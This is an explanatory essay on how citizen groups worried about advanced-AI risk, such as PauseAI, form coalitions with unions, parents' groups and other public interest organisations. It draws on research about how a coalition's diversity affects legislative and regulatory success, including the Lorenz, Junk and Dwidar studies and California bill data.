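# How citizen groups build coalitions with other public interest organisations on AI risk

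## Coalitions and the groups that campaign on AI

A coalition is a set of organisations that act together for a shared political aim while staying independent. In artificial intelligence (AI) politics, many of the organisations looking for coalition partners are citizen groups, meaning campaigns that rely mainly on volunteers or members of the public. These groups worry chiefly about advanced-AI risk, the danger that AI systems more capable than today's will cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. They approach public interest organisations, which here means any non-profit bodies that seek to benefit a wider public, including trade unions, churches, parents' groups and environmental campaigners. Most of these organisations came to AI from another cause, and they usually worry about damage that AI already does.

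### What counts as a coalition

Sociologists studied coalitions in the labour, peace and women's movements long before anyone campaigned on AI. *Social movement coalitions*, a review of that research by Van Dyke and Amos (2017), defines coalitions as collaborations in which distinct organisations pool resources to pursue shared goals. A merger is not a coalition by this definition, because the organisations stop being distinct. Two American union federations, the AFL and the CIO, merged into the AFL-CIO only after the AFL had widened its policy agenda to come closer to that of the CIO. Coalition partners do not need to bring their agendas together in this way, and any of them can leave.

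Members of a network commit to less than members of a coalition do. The Commons Social Change Library, an online collection of guides for activists, describes networks as people or groups who associate around shared interests without necessarily acting together. *Organizations, coalitions, and movements* (Diani and Bison, 2004) reserves the term "social movement" for dense informal networks whose members share a collective identity, whereas coalition partners pursue a specific goal with little shared identity. A union and a church can therefore back the same AI bill while keeping their separate identities.

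Lists of signatures are harder to classify. Signing a text takes little effort, and a signatory may never hear from the others again. A signed text is the work of a coalition when several organisations draft it together, recruit the signatories and then use it to press someone in power.

An ad hoc coalition forms for one letter, bill or event and has no permanent staff or rules. In October 2023, for example, three organisations coordinated an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They were Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in how others use data about them; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions; and Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. More than 100 organisations and experts signed. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* records that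 the three coordinators were also due to speak at a forum on AI and society in London the day before the summit opened. The other signatories only had to sign, so this example is close to being a list of names rather than a coalition.

Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization. Common interests and a common way of presenting the issue were necessary but not sufficient, even for a short alliance. The partners also had to keep managing conflicts among themselves.

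A standing coalition has a name, fixed members, staff and a way of taking decisions. One AI example is Stop Killer Robots, which non-governmental organisations founded in 2012 to seek a treaty on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject than advanced-AI risk. Not every lasting group of organisations is a campaign coalition. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* describes a lasting community of academic, civil society and industry organisations, but its members meet to work through questions about AI and do not campaign for a common demand.

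Some of these forms require more agreement between partners than others. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that a looser ideological fit may be enough for an ad hoc or casual alliance. They cite research on the American clean food movement of the late nineteenth century, in which western farmers, temperance campaigners and a consumers' league took political action together for different reasons. The farmers feared big business in the East, the temperance women thought impure food led to diseased appetites and so to drink, and the consumers' league held that women had a duty to protect the household. These differences helped broaden the coalition. AI campaigners may not be able to work in the same way, since some of them have doubted one another's motives as well as one another's reasons.

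### The groups

The best-known citizen group is PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in 2023 on the chat platform Discord. It demands a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. In a 2026 appeal for funds, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, say the group has an organised presence in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers. National chapters run their own activities under a common charter, and the central team can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. PauseAI is therefore a federation, one organisation with many branches, rather than a coalition. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach.

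Professional advocacy bodies rely on paid staff and donors more than on members. Four of them recur in campaigns on AI:

- The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, works on catastrophic risks from technology. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.
- ControlAI briefs politicians and develops policy proposals on the most capable AI systems. Da Rui and Fournes treat this as a different job from their own, which is to show politicians that voters care.
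- Encode began in 2020 as a youth organisation opposed to biased algorithms and later took up catastrophic risk as well, so it has a foot in both of the camps described below.
- The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, combines technical research with public advocacy.

PauseAI and ControlAI are also focused groups, organisations that campaign on one issue only, here the dangers of advanced AI.

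Public interest organisations that work mainly on other issues make up a much larger field. The TUC exists to defend workers and took up AI because employers use it to hire, manage and dismiss them. In Europe, some of the money for such work comes from the European AI & Society Fund, which has 17 funding partners. The Fund's *Annual report 2025* lists support for 60 organisations and 14 fellows across 27 countries, and more than half of that group are social and environmental justice organisations.

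### Two kinds of worry, and the quarrel of 2023

Campaigners use "present harms" to mean the damage that AI already does, for example to jobs, children, privacy, artists, or local supplies of power and water. Advanced-AI risk covers dangers, including human extinction, from systems that do not exist yet. The main concern is superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Some remedies address both present harms and advanced-AI risk. A law that makes developers disclose how they test their models is useful both to someone refused a job by faulty software and to someone who fears that humans will lose control of a future system. Other remedies address only one, such as an audit of hiring software or a ban on building superintelligence.

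In 2023 the two camps quarrelled in public. The Future of Life Institute's letter in March drew a reply within days from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, AI ethics researchers who had written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They argued that the letter directed attention to hypothetical dangers and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

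Two months later, in May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most capable systems. People worried about extinction took these signatures as an admission from insiders, while many campaigners on present harms were suspicious because the same companies were asking governments to listen to them about regulation.

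The October letter to Sunak expresses that suspicion throughout. It describes the summit as a "closed-door event", too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks from systems whose makers were trying to influence how governments would regulate them. The signatories wrote that for millions of people the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now". UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, published the letter along with the TUC's comments. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), the organisers' press release, repeats the criticism of the summit's focus and adds that the communities and workers most affected had been left at the margins of the event.

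Not everyone was excluded. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research body critical of the technology industry, attended both days as a civil society representative. On the second day she told ministers and company executives that a few private firms risked entrenching their dominance over the economy and social institutions (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). She objected less to the subject of future risk than to who would gain power while governments discussed it.

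Disputes over money and ideas added to the distrust. Much of the early funding for work on advanced-AI risk came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good. In its *AI Insight Forum Statement*, a submission to the United States Senate's 2023 forums on AI, the civil society group Fidutam objected that some of the wealthiest people in technology were putting their resources into long-term risk and drawing support away from groups that work on algorithmic injustice. It also alleged that leading figures in effective altruism had ties to racism. Fidutam gave no figures to show that support had been diverted, and alarm about extinction may have brought in money and attention that present harms would never have attracted. But campaigners who believe that a potential ally is drawing support away from their cause will distrust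 it even without such evidence.

Fidutam did not side with either camp. It consulted the Future of Life Institute on long-term safeguards, and it told senators that the infighting had left them with a "false choice", because work on biased policing or mass surveillance would "invariably" help with long-term safety too. "Invariably" is too strong, for the reason given above, but the choice was false in the sense that a legislature can pass more than one law.

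Campaigners on advanced-AI risk had their own fear, that their cause would be diluted. If extinction is possible, a campaign that spreads its effort over every complaint about AI may win many small changes without reducing the most important risk. Da Rui and Fournes still raised this worry in 2026, when they listed ways the movement could fail, including being pulled off its mission as it grows and being seen as an enemy of technology in general.

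The split persisted after the events of 2023. *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a small civil society response divided between advocates who address immediate harms and those who prioritise extinction risk. By 2026, however, the two sides were more willing to sign the same statements, such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

### Why small groups look for allies

Part of the reason is money. PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, and da Rui and Fournes warned in their fundraising appeal that its funds would last only until October 2026. Fundraisers have good reason to stress how little they have, but the order of magnitude is not in doubt. Protests have also been small. The largest AI safety protest up to that point, a march in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.

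Companies spend far more than these groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, which draws on federal disclosures. PauseAI's total spending since its foundation would cover roughly a week at that rate. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

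These totals come from company disclosures, which cover lobbying on every subject, so they include chip exports and social media rules as well as AI safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a narrower figure of almost $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025.

The Campaign Legal Center found in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and dark money groups do not disclose their donors. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

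In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) traced $50.7 million of spending in the primaries to two rival networks. OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded one of them, Leading the Future. The other, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation than its rival. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it goes to elections. Citizen groups therefore face companies on both sides of the argument over regulation, rather than a single bloc opposed to every rule. Companies on either side can outspend them many times over, and even the friendlier ones are building the systems that PauseAI wants to stop.

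Since citizen groups cannot match that spending, they try to offer politicians voters instead. Da Rui and Fournes recall a conference in Brussels in February 2026 at which Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. They conclude that good briefings fail without a constituency behind them. One anecdote cannot establish that, but it fits an account they draw on from the sociologist Charles Tilly, in which political leaders take notice of a movement because of its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A large union adds numbers that PauseAI would need years to recruit, and a church may add respectability. But a new partner can weaken unity, because it has its own members to satisfy and its own view of what is wrong with AI.

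On its website, PauseAI tells volunteers to look for common ground with other groups and not to push them away for not sharing all its ideas. But Da Rui and Fournes want no association with general anti-AI sentiment and refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence. PauseAI therefore has fewer acceptable partners than there are organisations angry about AI.

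## How a coalition's make-up affects lawmakers

Junk (2019), in *Success through cooperation*, studied lobbying on 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Advocates who shared information, coordinated strategy or campaigned together had more perceived influence than those who worked alone. The gain was largest for advocates who had spent little on the issue themselves, and it faded among the biggest spenders. Perceived influence may overstate the benefit, since advocates who have worked hard with allies may credit the alliance with a result that would have happened anyway. The finding still suggests that a group with little money, such as PauseAI, can gain from partners who have more.

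### Why unlike supporters carry more weight

The main theory assumes that lawmakers do not know which bills can pass. In the US Congress, a committee's chair largely decides which of the bills sent to it get any attention, and most get none. Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, models the expected worth of taking up a bill as its value to the chair multiplied by the probability that it will pass once the committee considers it. If a chair values one bill at 10 and gives it a 10% chance of passing, its expected worth is 1. A bill that she values at only 4 but gives a 50% chance has an expected worth of 2, so she should take that one up first.

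A committee chair knows whether she wants a bill to pass, but it is hard for her to judge how likely that is. The bill needs the approval of the committee, the full chamber, the other chamber and the president, and most legislators take no position on a bill until it is moving through the legislature. So the chair looks for clues, and one she can read quickly is the list of organisations for and against the bill.

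In Lorenz's example, three drug companies support a health bill. They appeal to largely the same legislators, mainly those who depend on the drug industry or sympathise with it. If a doctors' association, a health insurer and a consumer group support the bill instead, the coalition is the same size but reaches legislators who rely on three different sets of people for re-election. The bill then has a better chance of surviving every stage, and the committee chair can see that before spending any of the committee's time on it.

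A diverse coalition is also harder to assemble, because organisations with different members and priorities take longer to negotiate a joint position and find it harder to maintain. Lorenz, drawing on Robin Phinney's research on the American welfare reform of the 1990s, argues that this difficulty gives lawmakers more reason to believe what the coalition tells them. Junk argues in *When Diversity Works* that when "strange bedfellows" such as businesses and non-governmental organisations lobby together, policymakers can infer that different interests have already found a compromise, which saves legislators some of the bargaining.

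A lawmaker learns less from many letters from one sector than from letters from several. The tenth trade association usually has the same reasons as the first, and one office may have organised all ten letters. *Public Pressure*, which covers millions of public comments on US federal agencies' draft rules, found that 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of the comments. Most of those organisations lobby in the same coalitions. An official who receives a million comments may therefore learn little more than how many people a few organisations can reach.

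In this theory, lawmakers use the list of supporters as a mental shortcut. The strongest version is in *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013), which proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility rather than the content of its claims. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist who studies the lobbying of federal agencies, added another explanation in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). She thinks organisations that differ from each other also pool different information and so write better proposals. If lawmakers respond only to the supporters' names, a union can help an AI bill by signing a letter, but if they respond to the content, its staff need to help write the proposal.

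### Bills in Congress

Lorenz tested the signalling theory on 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. The non-profit MapLight had collected organisations' public positions on these bills from letters, websites and news reports. For each bill, Lorenz counted how many different industries and causes the supporters represented, out of a possible 430, and subtracted the number on the opposing side. He looked at whether a committee had marked up the bill (met to consider amendments) or sent it on to the full chamber.

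Bills backed by about 18 more industries and causes had a 9.3% higher probability of committee action, while those backed by about 43 more organisations had a 10.8% lower probability. Each comparison is between one standard deviation below the average and one above it. Campaign contributions from the interests behind a bill made no reliable difference.

The result for size does not mean that another supporter always hurts. Lorenz's model holds diversity constant, and it counts supporters in three overlapping ways: their margin over opponents, the total number of groups active on the bill, and how evenly matched the two sides are. His coefficients can be added up to show what one more supporter goes with. (The figures are for odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

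| The new supporter | When supporters already outnumber opponents | When opponents outnumber supporters |
|---|---|---|
| From an industry or cause already on the list | about 1% lower odds | about 2% higher odds |
| From a new industry or cause | about 2% higher odds | about 6% higher odds |

A campaign with many opponents therefore has some reason to recruit familiar allies as well as unfamiliar ones, though unfamiliar allies help more.

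The benefit of diversity also depended on who held power. Lorenz found it for bills whose sponsors belonged to the majority party, and in periods of divided government, when no single party controls both chambers and the White House. He found no reliable benefit for minority-party bills or under unified government. He takes this as support for the signalling theory, because a bill has to satisfy a wider range of legislators under divided government, so a sign of broad appeal should be more useful to a chair.

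Two Republican health bills illustrate the measure. The 21st Century Cures Act, a medical research bill, had 150 organisations from 26 interests (industries or causes) in favour and only 7, from 5 interests, against. It passed with support from both parties. The American Health Care Act of 2017, which would have replaced much of the Affordable Care Act, had 32 organisations from 17 interests in favour and 82 from 32 interests against, and it failed. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz adds the 2017 tax cuts, which became law with fewer organisations for them than against, but with supporters from a wider range of interests. These are loose illustrations, because party leaders can push a bill through committee whoever supports it, as they did with the 2017 health bill.

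### Bills in California

California's legislature keeps unusually good records of which organisations support each bill. Organisations send formal letters to its committees, and committee staff list the senders in a public analysis of the bill. A political scientist used these lists to code the support for 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018, mainly to learn when groups that represent racial minorities succeed. The study counts a bill as a success if both chambers passed it, even if the governor later vetoed it. It treats all the organisations on one side of a bill as a coalition, even if they had never spoken to each other.

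The study sorts organisations into 14 types, such as business, labour and government, and gives each coalition a diversity score:

D = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is the share of the coalition's members that belong to one type. The sum of the squared shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Subtracting it from 1 gives a measure of diversity.

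Suppose a coalition of twenty groups has 18 AI safety organisations, one union and one church. Their shares are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The squares of these shares are 0.81, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.815. Subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.185. If the twenty groups were divided evenly among five types, each share would be 0.20 and each square 0.04. The squares would add up to 0.20, giving a score of 0.80.

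| How twenty groups divide among types | Sum of squared shares | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| All of one type | 1.000 | 0 |
| 18, 1 and 1 | 0.815 | 0.185 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Five types with 4 each | 0.200 | 0.80 |
| Ten types with 2 each | 0.100 | 0.90 |

The score rises quickly with the first few types and slowly after that. Going from five types to ten adds only 0.10.

Bills with more diverse support passed more often. With other factors equal, a full unit of diversity went with about 20 to 25% higher odds of passage, though no coalition can gain quite that much because the score never reaches 1. The step from 0.185 to 0.80 is 0.615 of a unit, which goes with about 12 to 15% higher odds (1.20^0.615 to 1.25^0.615). For a bill with a 50% chance of passing, that would raise the chance to about 53%.

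Most coalitions could not manage even that increase. Coalitions without a racial minority group had an average score of 0.39, while those with one averaged 0.60, not counting the minority groups themselves. A rise from 0.39 to 0.60 would increase a 50% chance to about 51%.

Larger coalitions also had better odds. Each supporter above the average number was associated with 1 to 3% higher odds, so ten more would raise the odds by roughly 10 to 34%. On these figures, a coalition could match the gain from 0.185 to 0.80 by adding between 4 and 14 supporters of any type. In Congress, by contrast, bills with larger coalitions did worse once Lorenz had allowed for diversity. The two studies cover different legislatures and stages and measure diversity differently, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible, but there is reason not to assume that adding supporters is useless.

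However, the larger a coalition already was, the less it gained from becoming more diverse, and the more diverse it was, the less it gained from growing. For bills without a racial minority group among their supporters, the effect of diversity was close to zero across coalition sizes. For bills with such a group, diversity helped small coalitions but did not reliably help large ones. The three-point gain in the worked example may therefore be an overestimate.

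The results differed for coalitions whose members had often cooperated before. The researcher measured how often the organisations behind a bill had previously taken the same side, and repeated the analysis on the quarter of bills whose supporters had the most shared history. Among these bills, diversity was still associated with success, while size seemed to matter less. In the full set of bills, coalitions that were both large and diverse had gained even less when they included minority groups, but in this quarter that disadvantage largely disappeared. This may be because legislators see a large, mixed coalition as a real alliance if its members regularly work together, and otherwise as a set of separate interests.

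Two police reform bills from the 2019–2020 session illustrate shared history between coalition members. Both faced strong opposition from police unions. SB 731, backed by 66 organisations of six types, failed, while AB 392, backed by more than 200 organisations of eight types, passed. The civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice supported both bills, each time alongside a large union. It had sided 27 times with the union that backed AB 392, the Service Employees International Union, and only 13 times with the one that backed SB 731. Because AB 392 also had the larger and more varied coalition, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of past cooperation.

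*Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,914 California climate bills from 2001 to 2020 and reports larger figures, but from a less precise measure. Its index of support combines the number of letters with the variety of their senders, and gives less weight to letters from organisations that lobby heavily. Bills without letters of support had about a 52% chance of getting through committee, compared with 84% for bills near the top of the index. But the index cannot separate the variety of supporters from their number. A bill with 51 supporters, mostly of similar types, scored about 7, as did one with 23 supporters who were twice as varied.

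Cohen and colleagues also found that the index made no difference once ten or more major lobbyists had written in support. Letters from small organisations seem to matter most when powerful ones have not joined in, which is encouraging for citizen groups that cannot afford lobbyists. The findings fit less easily with the signalling theory, because a letter takes little effort and the researchers could not tell whether the writers had coordinated. If uncoordinated letters from varied groups work, the effort of assembling a coalition cannot fully explain why diversity persuades. Legislators may simply read the list to see which constituencies would be pleased.

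### When few people are watching

The value of a diverse coalition depends on an issue's salience, meaning how much attention it gets from lobbyists, the media or voters. Junk, who measured salience among lobbyists, compared 122 coalitions on 50 issues in the same five European countries and assessed how far each had obtained the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions did better than uniform ones on salient issues, but worse on issues with low salience.

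In *Signal Rockets in a Crowd*, Junk argues that when many lobbyists compete over an issue, policymakers worry more about the political cost of a decision that lacks broad support. They also have too many demands to examine one by one, so they need a quick way to gauge preferences. Junk adds that outside pressure gives the members of a mixed coalition a stronger incentive to settle their differences. On an obscure issue, a mixed coalition still has to work to agree, but policymakers have less need for its signal of broad support. A few organisations that already agree can move faster and ask for something more specific.

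Evidence from American federal agencies complicates this. After Congress passes a law, agencies write the detailed rules for carrying it out. They must publish a draft and answer the comments they receive. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examines comments that several organisations signed jointly, on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. It uses plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that appear in both a comment and the final rule, and treats these matches as a sign of influence.

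Coalitions of different kinds of organisation had more influence by this measure. Dwidar's example in the Niskanen Center interview was a company such as Sony working with an advocacy group such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Bipartisan coalitions had no such advantage. An example would be the ACLU, which leans Democratic, joining the National Rifle Association, which leans Republican. The two kinds of variety were only weakly correlated (about 0.1), so Dwidar could distinguish between them.

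A coalition may have asked for what the agency already intended to do, so shared wording does not prove influence. The method also misses cases where a coalition persuades an agency to delete something. Comments often quote the draft rule, which could distort the scores, so Dwidar removed the quotations from about 225 comments by hand. The new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.92.

Coalitions of every kind had more influence when salience was low. Junk's finding could also be true, since it concerns the advantage of diverse coalitions over uniform ones. Any coalition may get more of what it wants when an issue gets little attention, because fewer people are pushing the other way. However, diversity helped on average with agency rules, many of which are obscure, whereas Junk's results suggest it should be a handicap on obscure issues. The setting may explain the difference, since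 agency officials have to read and answer comments however little attention a rule attracts, and they may value the wider information that a mixed coalition supplies.

In the 2019 interview, Dwidar reported that better-resourced coalitions had no more influence than others, but the version she published in 2021 found that better-resourced and larger coalitions both had more. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* covers comments by groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. Working in a coalition did not by itself make their advocacy for disadvantaged members more influential. The influential coalitions had both varied members and financial capacity. This gives a citizen group a reason to prefer a partner that is different from it and also has staff and money.

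### Does diversity cause success?

None of these researchers could assign coalitions to bills at random, so their results are correlations. The most obvious alternative explanation is that good bills attract diverse support. Unions and businesses may both endorse a proposal because it is cheap, popular and well drafted, and legislators may pass it for the same reasons, paying little attention to the endorsements.

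Fred Upton, the committee chairman behind the Cures Act, spent years building consensus and combining his favoured provisions with other legislators' research priorities. That work could have produced both the bill's long list of supporters and the votes to pass it. A sponsor can also win over unlike groups by removing whatever they object to. The bill then gains broad support and passes because it does less. This is the most worrying possibility for AI campaigners, because a count of bills passed does not measure how much of the original demand was kept.

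A bill's success may also attract support, rather than result from it. Organisations have more reason to take a position on a bill once it is moving, and a list of supporters usually becomes more varied as it grows. Lorenz tried to account for this by controlling for the total number of groups active on each bill. He argues that there is no evidence that new kinds of organisation consistently join the supporters' side as a bill advances. This is a reasonable assumption, but he did not test it. His finding that diversity matters more under divided government does not settle the question either, because a bill with broad appeal should do better in those conditions whether or not anyone looks at the list of supporters.

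The sample is also skewed, because MapLight concentrates on bills that advance or make the news. Committees approved about 21% of the bills it covered, compared with 7% of all bills. Lorenz expects this to make his estimates too low. The California researcher notes that campaigners may build their largest and most varied coalitions for the bills that are hardest to pass, which could also make the estimates too low. The true effect could be larger or smaller than the published figures. Similar results from Congress, California, federal agencies and five European countries make it unlikely that diversity has no effect, but the California estimates suggest that the effect is modest.

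### What follows for campaigns on AI

AI has become a salient issue in Junk's sense of attracting lobbyists' attention. The rise in AI companies' lobbying spending described earlier is indirect evidence that more advocates are competing over it. Diverse support should therefore help more on a prominent AI bill now than it would have when few lobbyists cared about the subject.

The first partners of a different type add the most to a coalition's diversity score. Four AI safety organisations on their own score 0, and adding a fifth doesn't change that. If the fifth member is a union instead, the score rises to 0.32. Adding a church and a parents' group takes it to 0.61, and three more organisations of three new types would bring it only to 0.78. These scores depend on how a researcher sorts organisations, and a legislator may sort them differently. An actors' union and a nurses' union might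 both count as labour in a dataset, but they represent different voters. Lorenz's categories divide industries more finely than causes, which makes business coalitions look more varied than coalitions of campaigners.

A well-known bill can still contain clauses that attract little attention, such as the amount of computing power that brings a model under the law or the definition of an incident that a company must report. Junk studied whole issues rather than clauses, but if her result also holds for clauses, a few organisations with the same aim and enough expertise may do better on such details than a broad alliance. Dwidar's evidence suggests remaining open to any partner that can contribute technical information, especially once the argument moves from the legislature to an agency.

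Dwidar's results give no reason to expect that recruiting from both left and right will impress an agency. Elected legislators may respond differently, particularly under divided government, when a bill needs votes from both parties. Lorenz's measure cannot show whether they do, because it does not directly capture ideology.

Being new puts AI groups at a disadvantage, and they can do little about it in the short run. A group as young as PauseAI has had few chances to side with a union or a church on earlier bills. If the California findings on shared history apply to PauseAI, it would gain more from working with the same few partners on several bills than from collecting a new list of names for each one. Joining organisations that have already worked together might also give a new group some of the benefit sooner, though nobody has tested that.

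## Which organisations become allies and what each wants

An organisation can agree with an AI group about a bill and still refuse to join a coalition for it. Joining takes staff time, ties the organisation's name to partners it does not control, and may annoy members who think other groups should handle AI. In their review, Van Dyke and Amos group the research on why social movement organisations form coalitions under five headings: social ties, organisational structure, ideology and identity, the institutional environment (the political and legal setting), and resources. *Van Dyke and Grad Student Publish Article on Movement Coalitions* (UC Merced, 2017), their university's account of the review, adds that commitment and trust help a coalition to last.

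### Why organisations join or stay out

Personal ties let one organisation check another before committing. A nurse who volunteers for an AI group can tell her union that the group is sincere, and tell the group which official to ring. Most AI groups are too young to have many members like her, so they may need a go-between. Political scientists have found that coalitions are more likely when a third party brings potential partners together. Encode could do this, since it works on both biased algorithms and catastrophic risk.

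A common threat can unite organisations that have few ties. Nella Van Dyke's 2003 study of protest at American colleges between 1930 and 1990 found that local threats tended to unite groups within one movement, while larger threats that affected several constituencies brought different movements together. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban would have endangered state laws protecting children, workers and artists, so organisations that had never worked together had the same reason to object.

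Partners also need to believe that they want compatible things. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025), an American grant-maker, reviewed research on how coalitions form and found that organisations look for partners they believe share their views and offer those partners better terms. Mistaken beliefs can therefore keep potential allies apart. If a racial justice group thinks that everyone who worries about extinction belongs to effective altruism, it may never find out that a local PauseAI chapter consists of teachers and retired engineers. A common opponent can help, and AI companies are an obvious one, though they are less convincing in that role when an AI safety group takes money from their employees.

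Organisations with few resources have more reason to seek coalition partners, and most studies find that they do so more often than well-resourced ones, though a sizeable minority find the opposite. The findings may conflict because very poor groups would like to join but have nothing to offer, while very rich ones see no need to compromise. If so, the groups in between would be the most willing and useful partners. PauseAI has a small budget, so it may be close to having too little to offer.

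Marie Hojnacki's 1997 study of American interest groups treats the decision to join an alliance as a trade-off between the benefits of pooled effort and the loss of independence. Groups tended to join when the alliance already included organisations they considered vital to success, or when they faced strong organised opposition. They tended to work alone when their interest in the issue was narrow, or when potential partners seemed to have little to contribute. A campaign that exists only to stop superintelligence has a narrow interest almost by definition, so it gives up more with every compromise on the text than a consumer group with twenty other campaigns does.

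The fear of losing members is clearest in the labour movement. Nurses and teachers may want strict limits on AI, while construction unions have often backed data centres because their members build them. A union federation that signed a call to halt data centre construction would be siding with some affiliates against others. Before asking for a signature, an AI group should find out which members would object and whether a different request would avoid the problem.

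### The People's AI Action Plan

The largest American coalition of potential allies formed in July 2025, just before President Trump published his AI plan. The AI Now Institute, which helped lead the effort, announced that more than 90 organisations were launching a People's AI Action Plan as a "direct counter-weight" to the president's agenda. The list under the announcement has 88 names, including the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen, Friends of the Earth, Oxfam America and the Writers Guild of America East. By March 2026 the coalition had more than 130 members, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *People's AI Action Plan*.

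The coalition concentrates on present harms. Its mission statement mentions jobs, public institutions, children's safety online, energy, monopolies, air and water, and its account of the dangers focuses on schools, hospitals, workplaces, policing and immigration. The launch announcement mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. Amba Kak told reporters that the coalition kept asking "What about our jobs, our air, water, our children?" and expected the White House to answer by talking about China. The AI Now Institute later reposted these remarks.

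At its launch, the biggest alliance of American public interest organisations on AI had no prominent member whose main concern was advanced-AI risk. PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and Encode are missing from the launch list. The organisers may never have asked them, or they may have declined because the plan left out that risk. Some may have joined later.

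Organisations that sign the plan endorse only a broad aim, AI policy that "puts people first", and pursue it through their own campaigns. This allows organisations with serious disagreements to sign together. Mothers Against Media Addiction (MAMA), a parents' group, and Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, both signed. MAMA had supported the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make platforms protect minors, while Fight for the Future had opposed it for fear of censorship. They could both oppose the industry's influence over AI policy without changing their positions on that bill.

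Many of the members had also worked together before, so a newcomer would be joining people who already have habits, friendships and grudges. SEIU, for example, signed alongside an affiliate of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, its frequent partner on California bills.

### The allies one by one

**Unions.** Cathy Kennedy, president of National Nurses United, said at the plan's launch that nurses opposed the use of patients as "guinea pigs for unregulated and untested AI technology". She supported using AI to help nurses care for patients but opposed using it to cut hospitals' labour costs. Her union is not on the launch list, but SEIU and AFT, the two largest unions that are, have close to four million members between them. Unions also have lobbyists, local branches and long relationships with legislators.

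Kennedy's demand for testing fits well with the control of advanced AI, since rules against using untested systems in hospitals and releasing untested frontier models rest on the same principle. The two aims diverge once an employer offers a good contract, because a union that wins guarantees on staffing and retraining may have no further quarrel with a company that is building superintelligence. A campaigner could reply that AI able to do nearly all work would make such guarantees worthless, but union officials would then have to use their current bargaining power on a threat their members have not yet faced.

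**Artists and performers.** The Writers Guild of America East has experience winning limits on AI. After the 2023 strike by film and television writers, studios accepted that AI could not count as a writer under the contract and that they could not force writers to use it. Performers have campaigned for consent and payment when a studio digitally copies their face or voice. Well-known artists can attract press coverage that an AI safety group would struggle to get.

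Groups that represent creative workers mostly make demands about who owns creative work and who gets paid for it. A company could license and pay generously for every book and film it trains on and still build a system that nobody can control. Strict rules on consent might make training data scarcer and more expensive, which could slow development a little, but richer companies would find it easier to pay.

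**Parents and child-safety groups.** MAMA joined a coalition whose mission calls for "safe online spaces for children". Parents have moral standing, and legislators from both parties welcome them. A legislator may listen more closely to a parent who has lost a child than to a technical briefing. Child-safety and AI safety campaigners also both believe that a company should show a product is safe before releasing it to the public.

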